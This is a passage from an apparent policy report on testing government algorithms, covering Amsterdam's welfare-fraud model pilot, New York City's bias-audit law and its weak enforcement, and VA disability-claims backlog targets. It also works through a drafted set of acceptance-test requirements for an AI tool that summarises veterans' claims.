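From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all new applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also led to more investigations than before, and these were hardly any more likely to find a problem. In November the city announced that it would shelve the project.

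Lighthouse Reports has a convincing explanation for the extra investigations. More than half of the past cases used for training had needed investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people, so a threshold that suited the training data was far too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Chance may have played a part. The developers had also corrected a gap they saw in older cases, and they may have fitted the correction too closely to those cases. New applicants may also have differed from the old ones.

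The experts' approvals didn't predict any of this, because the experts had reviewed the design without testing it. But the pilot worked as an acceptance test should, because the city had defined success in advance and could therefore recognize failure and stop. Officials in Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that they had never run code to check whether their fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

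The city could have run a safer pilot by letting Smart Check score new applications in the background while caseworkers continued to decide whom to investigate. Nobody would have faced an investigation because of an untested model, and the city could have compared the model with its caseworkers on the same applications. The actual pilot did not allow this comparison because the model replaced the caseworkers.

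### New York City's bias audits

New York City wrote one audit measure into law. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software. It mostly affects private employers but also covers city agencies. Employers who use an automated tool to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates about the tool.

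The audit is built on the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. For tools that score candidates, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer who posts a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it, although other discrimination laws still apply.

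#### How few employers posted audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted audits and 12 notices.

The others may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they use a tool in one of these ways, and two companies could use identical software but only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers who answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", since nobody outside a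 company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

Employers also had good reason not to publish bad results. The fine for not posting an audit is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for one violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone win a larger discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a related study that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it.

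#### What the ratio left out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected 116 audits, and found a ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of them. They also found that the ratios were less exact than they looked. In 83 percent of the audits, some candidates' race or sex was unknown. If *x* candidates are missing from the figures, a group's true selection rate lies somewhere between these limits:

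selected ÷ (applied + *x*) and (selected + *x*) ÷ (applied + *x*)

Suppose that in the example above, another 50 candidates hadn't stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 40 ÷ 150, or 27 percent, and their impact ratio would be 0.53. If the tool selected all 50 instead, the ratio would be 1.2. On these extreme assumptions, 70 percent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might have been below 0.8. If the missing candidates resembled the others in race and sex, 28 percent of the ratios were below 0.8.

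The data behind the ratios could be even worse. Employers may use an audit that pools data from many companies, so the results may reflect little or none of their own hiring. Auditors may use invented "test data" if there is too little real data, and 16 percent of the audit reports did. One audit used a random number generator, which produces scores that come out about equal for every group but have nothing to do with the tool. The formula was also ambiguous in practice. No group's ratio should exceed 1, but 54 percent of audits contained at least one that did, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

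#### The comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Both teams worked from the same law, so clear criteria weren't enough. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

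The auditors also tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline, posing as members of the public. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. Both writers work for DCI, a company that sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

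The department had identified the 32 companies from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers who had posted audits, so its review didn't cover employers who ignored the law. The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It said that it had limited resources and no evidence of widespread violations. The lack of evidence is a weak reason, since a department that loses most complaints and doesn't look for violations will rarely find evidence of them.

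The city also can't be sure which AI tools its own agencies use. In August 2026, the comptroller's office followed up on an earlier audit and found that the city still relied on agencies to report their own tools (City & State, 2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools. The increase could reflect better reporting, more use of AI, or both.

### Fixed tests and changing tests

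New York's ratio shows the appeal of a fixed measure. If every auditor calculated it the same way on real data, job seekers could compare employers, the city could see whether hiring tools were becoming fairer, and vendors would know what to aim for. GSA uses its fixed set of tests for much the same purpose.

But people who know the measure in advance can game it. An employer worried about the four-fifths rule can keep adjusting a tool, or choosing different data, until every ratio is just above 0.8. New York's audits also weren't very comparable, even with a fixed measure. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors to only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some reused the previous year's data, others used new data, and most gave no version number for the software. Some employers and auditors also posted new audits in place of the old ones.

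Unannounced tests are much harder to prepare for. The comptroller's phone calls worked because the operators couldn't tell them from real complaints. Bevan and Hood recommended the same kind of unpredictability for hospital inspections. But results from changing tests are hard to compare. If a system scores 92 percent in January and 85 percent on different cases in July, the system may have become worse or the cases may have become harder, and a vendor facing a penalty will argue that the cases became harder.

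An agency can get most of both benefits by fixing the measure and the passing score in the contract and drawing new, secret cases from recent work before each test. To separate harder cases from a worse system, it could run the old and new versions of the software on both sets of cases. With invented results:

| Version | January's cases | July's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 91% correct | 90% correct |
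| New | 94% correct | 84% correct |

The old version does about equally well on both sets, so July's cases probably aren't harder. The new version does better only on the cases the vendor may have seen, which suggests that someone fitted it to them. If both versions had scored about 84 percent in July, a change in the caseload would be the likelier explanation. The agency can make this comparison only if the old version still exists, so the contract should require the vendor to keep it. The contract also has to give the agency the right to test without warning. GSA's standard clause already gives the government a broad right to assess AI models, but it doesn't set any measures or passing scores.

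New test cases cost money because experts must work out the right answer to each one. The experts may also disagree, just as Amsterdam's investigators could disagree about whether an application was worth investigating. An agency could therefore run new tests frequently on systems that affect people's rights or safety, and less often on a chatbot that answers questions about office supplies.

### Who should hold the test and who should pay for it

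Vendors should not control the tests of their own systems, for the same reason that schedulers in Phoenix should not have controlled the dates used to calculate veterans' waiting times. M-25-22 makes the agency responsible for testing. But the office that bought the system may also want it to pass, since a failure would make its decision look bad. It would be better for the agency to give the test cases and final scoring to a separate evaluation team, and to let the agency's inspector general repeat a sample of the tests. The buying office would still have to help write the tests, because its staff know which cases matter.

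Under New York's law, the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or in the outcome, but one who reports embarrassing results may not be hired again the next year. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor who graded tools as having "passed" various standards, sometimes when information on most candidates was missing. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The audits don't prove that the pressure to please employers affected them, and employers may have posted only the good results.

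The best evidence about third-party auditors comes from air pollution regulation. Wright and colleagues cite studies that found systematic evidence of false data from both regulated companies and third-party auditors. Software audits may differ, but the incentives look similar enough that a government should not let a vendor choose its own auditor.

The government should therefore pay for the acceptance test directly, as part of the cost of buying the system. If it wants vendors to pay, it can charge them a fee and choose the tester itself. Vendors should still pay for their own routine monitoring, which M-25-22 encourages agencies to require, because they need it to find and fix faults. But an agency should not accept a system based on the vendor's monitoring results alone.

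Testing would be expensive for small agencies if each did all of it alone. A central body such as GSA could test general abilities once, including how often a model invents facts or breaks rules, and each agency could then pay only for tests on its own cases. Agencies could also share their results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to a public repository in a standard format and keep old audits available. A similar repository for government systems, if it published the measures and scores but not the test cases, would let an auditor see whether a tool that passed at one agency had failed at another.

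## A worked example: requirements for a tool that helps decide disability claims

The Department of Veterans Affairs set a demanding target for disability claims in the 2010s and now uses AI to help process them. Officials writing requirements for such a tool can learn from its experience what might go wrong. Both the target and the tool stem from the mandate to give veterans timely and accurate decisions.

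### The 125-day target and its results

In 2010 the secretary of veterans affairs, Eric Shinseki, set a goal of eliminating the disability claims backlog in 2015. He defined the backlog as claims more than 125 days old. VA made this one of its priority goals, and VA's page about it, *Eliminate the Disability Claims Backlog*, adds two accuracy targets. One is for the share of medical conditions decided correctly, and the other is for the share of whole claims with no error that affects the veteran's benefits. In an example from GAO's *Veterans' Disability Benefits* (2014), a veteran claims five conditions and staff get one wrong, so the claim is 80 percent accurate on the first measure and 0 percent on the second.

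| Measure | Target for fiscal 2015 | Result in September 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims pending more than 125 days | 0% | 19.7% (71,352 claims) |
| Accuracy by condition | 98% | 96.0% |
| Accuracy by claim | 98% | 89.0% |

The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), the part of VA that decides claims, missed all three targets. Even so, the reported backlog had fallen 88 percent from its peak of 611,073 in March 2013. In fiscal 2015 alone, the average age of pending claims fell from 150 days to 93.

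VA came to call 98 percent accuracy by claim "virtually impossible", because service members who applied as they left the military claimed an average of 16 conditions each. If errors on different conditions were independent, VBA would have to decide each condition with 99.87 percent accuracy to get 98 percent of 16-condition claims completely right. But VA could have done that calculation before it set the target. In 2015 Allison Hickey, who ran VBA, called both goals "aspirational", according to WUSF.

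### What VBA neglected or misrecorded

In April 2013 VBA told its offices to finish every claim more than two years old within 60 days. If some evidence was still missing, staff could issue a provisional decision, and VBA would stop counting the claim as pending. *Review of the Special Initiative To Process Rating Claims* (2014), by VA's Office of Inspector General, estimated that 7,823 veterans with provisional decisions were still waiting for final ones at the end of June. VBA reported only 1,258 claims pending for more than two years.

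One veteran's claim shows how this affected the averages. An office recorded a provisional decision after 806 days. When the missing evidence arrived, staff opened a new claim and finished it in one day. The records showed two completed claims averaging 403.5 days, but the veteran had waited 901 days for a final decision.

The deadline also affected accuracy. VA OIG found errors in 77 of the 240 decisions it reviewed, generally because offices felt pressure to finish within 60 days. At a July 2014 hearing, recorded in *Evaluation of the Process to Achieve VBA Goals* (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, 2015), the committee's chairman read out guidance that warned staff against ordering medical exams because a new request would have "a negative impact on our ability to meet the goal."

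A more lasting problem with the backlog figure was that it covered only certain categories of claim, although VA had described it as "any disability claim over 125 days old". According to VA OIG's *Review of Accuracy of Reported Pending Disability Claims Backlog Statistics* (2018), in the first half of fiscal 2016 alone, staff finished about 63,600 claims in other categories that had also needed a disability decision and taken more than 125 days. VBA therefore counted only about 79 percent of its slow claims. It generally worked on the counted claims first, so the others waited longer. None of the officials VA OIG interviewed knew who had chosen the categories.

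That is effort diversion, and it happened because the target set an exact number, 125, but left the term "claim" ambiguous. Some staff at the Montgomery office went further and gamed the count. They ordered medical exams under an uncounted category, then opened the counted claim and finished it the same day. Like the schedulers at VA's hospitals, they controlled the date the clock started.

Work outside the target probably suffered too. A member of the House committee said that the number of overdue requests to add a dependent grew from 9,367 in July 2010 to 192,322 in July 2014. More veterans may have made such requests over that period, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the target.

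The accuracy figures had ordinary measurement errors. GAO found that VBA's samples left out many claims that had moved between offices. In fiscal 2012, VBA decided 82.6 percent of the moved claims accurately, compared with 86.5 percent of the rest, so the published rate was probably a little too high.

### The same targets in 2026

VA still aims for 98 percent accuracy, but The War Horse, a news site that covers the military, reports recent accuracy of about 94 percent by condition and 84 percent by claim. VBA's average time to process a claim fell from 141 days in January 2025 to 81, according to a statement that Government Executive (2026) quotes in its coverage of an April hearing.

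VBA offered its staff a day off and 10 days of telework if they cut the backlog to a record low. They got it below 70,000 claims but missed the goal of 64,000, according to NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes*. VBA denied 35 percent of claims in fiscal 2024 and 39 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to internal data that NOTUS obtained. Veterans' pending requests for a second review also doubled. Employees said the clock restarts when a veteran challenges a denial, so a hasty denial can make the backlog look smaller.

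The mix of claims may have changed, so these figures don't prove that VBA is denying more valid claims. VA's checks suggest that accuracy has improved since 2024. But an official in the inspector general's office told NOTUS that VBA uses a limited checklist and that her auditors find more errors. In August, VA OIG (2026) reported that staff had closed some claims too early in both 2024 and 2025, without taking a required action against the claimant. It estimated that the 2024 errors would cost at least $964,000 a month until VBA fixed them.

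### Automated Decision Support

One reason for the faster decisions is Automated Decision Support (ADS), which VBA first tried at a single office in 2021, according to GovCIO Media & Research. The tool is part of a $485 million contract with IBM. It searches a veteran's file and federal records for important evidence and summarizes it on a sheet for a claims processor, the employee who decides the claim. The War Horse reports that ADS now covers more than 170 diagnostic codes. Paul Shute, who used to direct VBA's automation work, said that gathering and understanding evidence took about 86 percent of the time a claim was pending, so a good summary could save a lot of time.

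A VA official testified in 2026 that a trained employee, not AI, decides every disability claim (U.S. Medicine). This safeguard is important, but an employee who relies on an incomplete summary can still make the wrong decision. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined an early version of the project's automation, used for high blood pressure claims. The summaries lacked comprehensive blood pressure readings, and 16 of the 60 claims that auditors checked had inaccurate determinations, according to an extract in OrangeSlices AI's *VA OIG*.

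VA has since changed the system, and the inspector general accepted its progress in December 2025. A former claims processor who left that May still called it "really hit or miss", though one person's experience isn't enough to tell how often it fails. VBA's published accuracy rates don't measure this either, because they cover finished decisions. They include errors unrelated to the tool and miss summary errors that a processor caught.

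Recent audits show more about how VA buys and checks such tools than about the accuracy of the claims software ADS. The buyers of ADS told GAO that they had too few technical experts. In July 2026, GAO's chief scientist warned in *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026) that errors in generative AI could be hard to detect. The warning was general and was not a finding about ADS.

The best recent evidence on automated claims comes from a different VBA system, which follows fixed rules and can grant death benefits to survivors without human involvement. A 2022 law had required VA to plan for automation that "should not be end-to-end". VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) estimated that nearly all of 8,100 decisions or the letters announcing them had a legal or procedural defect, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence. Most of the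 survivors seemed to be entitled to the money, but at least 2 percent of the decisions led to improper payments, totaling at least $2.7 million.

VBA's checklist for these automated decisions mainly covered whether the software had extracted the data correctly and followed its rules. It left out many of the legal requirements that reviewers checked in ordinary claims. Software can pass such a check perfectly even if its rules are wrong.

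### A first draft of the requirements

The draft below illustrates requirements for a tool like ADS, which summarizes evidence for a claims processor. It is not VA's specification. The 98 percent threshold comes from VA's old target, and the other thresholds are invented.

The draft applies the 98 percent accuracy standard to summaries instead of decisions. A vendor doesn't control what a claims processor does with a summary, and could hardly promise 98 percent accurate decisions when VBA manages 84 percent. A summary fails if it omits, invents or misstates evidence in a way that would change the decision.

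| Element | Accurate decisions | Timely decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Veterans receive the benefits that the law gives them | Veterans wait less for a final decision |
| Measure | Share of claims whose summary has no error that would change the decision | Average days from the date VA first receives a claim to its final decision |
| Threshold | At least 98 percent, with 95 percent confidence | 10 percent fewer days than for similar claims without the tool |
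| Data | 149 random claims that the vendor has never seen, with no errors allowed | VBA's records of every claim for which the tool writes a summary |
| Tester | A VA team separate from the office that buys the tool | The same team, while the inspector general checks a sample of dates |
| Balancing measure | Time that processors spend on each claim | Share of decisions that VA reverses after a veteran's challenge |
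| Rule for revision | Test every major new version; review the threshold each year | Review the threshold each year; never restart the clock on an existing claim |

The balancing measures should show whether improving one goal is making the other worse. The definition of time addresses VBA's earlier problems because the clock keeps running after a provisional decision and doesn't restart when new evidence arrives.

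### Why the test needs 149 claims

Suppose the tool's summaries are right for exactly 98 percent of claims. The chance that *n* randomly drawn claims contain no errors is 0.98ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the tool is at least this accurate, the test must be large enough that this chance is no more than 5 percent:

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3

The team therefore needs 149 claims without an error. This is the smallest possible test, but even a tool that is right 99.5 percent of the time has only a 47 percent chance of passing it. With 386 claims, the team could allow up to three errors and still have 95 percent confidence, and the same tool would pass 87 percent of the time. The larger test is fairer to the vendor and makes VA less likely to reject a tool that would help veterans.

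### How a vendor could pass and still fail veterans

The most serious weakness is that an average can hide a small group. VA's own target for decisions had this problem. Suppose VBA decides 95 percent of claims with 99.5 percent accuracy and a rare 5 percent with 70 percent accuracy. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 99.5% + 0.05 × 70% = 98.025%

If VBA decided 400,000 claims a year and made 6,000 errors on 20,000 rare claims and 1,900 on the other 380,000, it would meet its 98 percent target even though it decided three in ten of the rare claims wrongly.

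A tool's summaries could be just as uneven. The 386-claim test would usually reject a tool with 98.025 percent accuracy, because that is so close to the limit. But suppose the rare group is only 1 percent of claims, and the tool is 99.9 percent accurate on all the others. Its overall accuracy is then 99.6 percent, and it would pass about 93 percent of the time while getting summaries wrong for three in ten veterans in the rare group. The vendor could get this result without cheating, just by spending its time on common conditions, where each improvement raises the score most.

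VBA has neglected unusual claims before. In August 2022, its central queue held 10,541 claims that were at least a year old, and more than 99 percent of them needed specialized teams that handle certain herbicide claims, as OrangeSlices AI reports in another extract from an inspector general's review. Software can also mishandle unusual claims. Auditors who tested VA's automated pay calculator found that it gave amounts too low for certain complex conditions, according to the Dayton Daily News article *VA’s disability calculator produced wrong results, costing some vets thousands of dollars*.

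The draft has other gaps:

- **Skipped claims.** The tool could decline to summarize difficult files. Those claims would drop out of both measures, much as some slow claims dropped out of VBA's backlog.
- **Long summaries.** A vendor could avoid omissions by listing almost everything in the file. Processors would then have to read it all or guess what mattered.
- **Averages for time.** If easy claims became much faster, the average could fall by 10 percent while the slowest claims took longer.
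- **Shared blind spots.** A tester who reads the summary first may overlook the same evidence that the tool missed.
- **Legal notices.** A summary could support the right payment but omit evidence that VA must describe in its letter to the veteran.

### The revised draft

The revision keeps the basic approach but gives rare claims their own test. It assumes that an official has chosen 10 groups of rare or complex claims.

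| Element | Accurate decisions | Timely decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Veterans with rare conditions receive the right benefits as reliably as others | No group of veterans waits longer because of the tool |
| Measure | As before, but an omission that makes the veteran's letter legally incomplete is also an error | Average days, and days for the slowest tenth of claims in each group |
| Threshold | At most 3 errors in 386 random claims, and at most 3 in 30 for each rare group | 10 percent fewer days on average, and no increase for the slowest tenth of any group |
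| Data | New, secret claims, including files that the tool skips; testers read the full file before the summary | Every eligible claim, including those that the tool skips |
| Tester | The separate team, while the inspector general repeats a sample | The separate team, while the inspector general checks a sample of dates |
| Balancing measure | Processors' time, share of claims skipped, and accuracy of decisions with and without the tool | Denials, and decisions that VA reverses after a challenge |
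| Rule for revision | Turn the tool off for any group that fails until a new version passes | Publish the reason before changing a threshold, a group or a definition |

A skipped file in the accuracy test counts as an error unless the official has agreed in advance that staff should handle that kind of claim.

The test of 30 claims can catch a tool that is often wrong about a group's claims, but passing it doesn't prove that the tool is accurate. A tool that is right on 70 percent of a group's claims would fail 99 percent of the time, and one that is right on 99 percent would almost always pass. But a tool that is right on 90 percent would pass about 65 percent of the time. To detect a 10 percent error rate reliably, VA would have to test more claims or combine results from several rounds.

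The comparison of decisions with and without the tool matters because a good summary doesn't guarantee a good decision. VA could assign similar claims at random to processors who see the summary and processors who don't, then have experts check both sets of decisions. Processors may trust the tool too much or ignore it when it is right. VA OIG found that staff had overridden VBA's rating software without good reason, partly because VBA didn't regularly review such overrides.

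Under this version, a vendor could still do well on the 10 groups and neglect an eleventh that nobody had thought of. The team should therefore review veterans' successful challenges each year for groups to add.

### Which choices belong to an accountable official

Some of the numbers in the draft are value judgments. A vendor can explain what its tool can do and what an improvement would cost, but it shouldn't decide what VA owes veterans. Those judgments should be made by a named official who answers to Congress, such as the under secretary for benefits, who runs VBA.

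One choice is whether to treat all errors as equally bad. Suppose two tools each mislead processors on 2 percent of 400,000 claims, but the first causes 8,000 veterans to lose money they are entitled to, while the second causes 8,000 to receive too much. Both tools get the same score under the draft. An official who considers wrongful denials worse could set a separate, stricter limit for them, but would have to accept more overpayments or slower decisions in return.

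The official should also decide:

- which rare groups get their own test, and how many errors VA will tolerate in each
- how much longer veterans may wait in exchange for fewer errors
- which claims a person must handle without the tool
- what counts as a final decision

The official should publish these choices, though not the test cases, and leave the models, software and methods to the vendor.

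### What the added checks cost

The revised test uses 386 random claims and 300 from the rare groups, or 686 in all, compared with 149 in the first draft. GAO gives two figures for estimating the work. VBA's quality reviewers checked at least five claims a day, while processors in a consistency study took about four hours to review an entire claim, or about two a day.

| | First draft | Revised draft |
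|---|---|---|
| Claims per test | 149 | 686 |
| Staff days at five claims a day | 30 | 137 |
| Staff days at two claims a day | 75 | 343 |

With two major versions a year, the revised test would take 274 to 686 staff days. At an invented cost of $800 a day, that is roughly $220,000 to $550,000 a year. Comparing processors with and without the tool would cost extra, and so would second opinions when experts disagreed.

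This is small next to a $485 million contract, but the people who can judge claims are scarce. In that time they could have decided about 1,400 other claims, at four hours per claim. VBA may be able to free some of the time by changing its existing checks. GAO calculated in 2014 that better sampling would save about 1,000 staff days a year while keeping VBA's accuracy estimates as precise as it wanted, though VBA may have changed its methods since.

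Testing also delays improvements. Twenty reviewers would need more than three weeks to review 686 claims at the slower rate, and veterans would wait that long for a better version. For an urgent fix to one group's summaries, the team could test the fix on 30 new claims from that group and a small random sample of the rest, then run the full test after releasing it. The official would also have to decide whether to accept a somewhat higher risk of new errors for a few weeks in order to correct a known error sooner.
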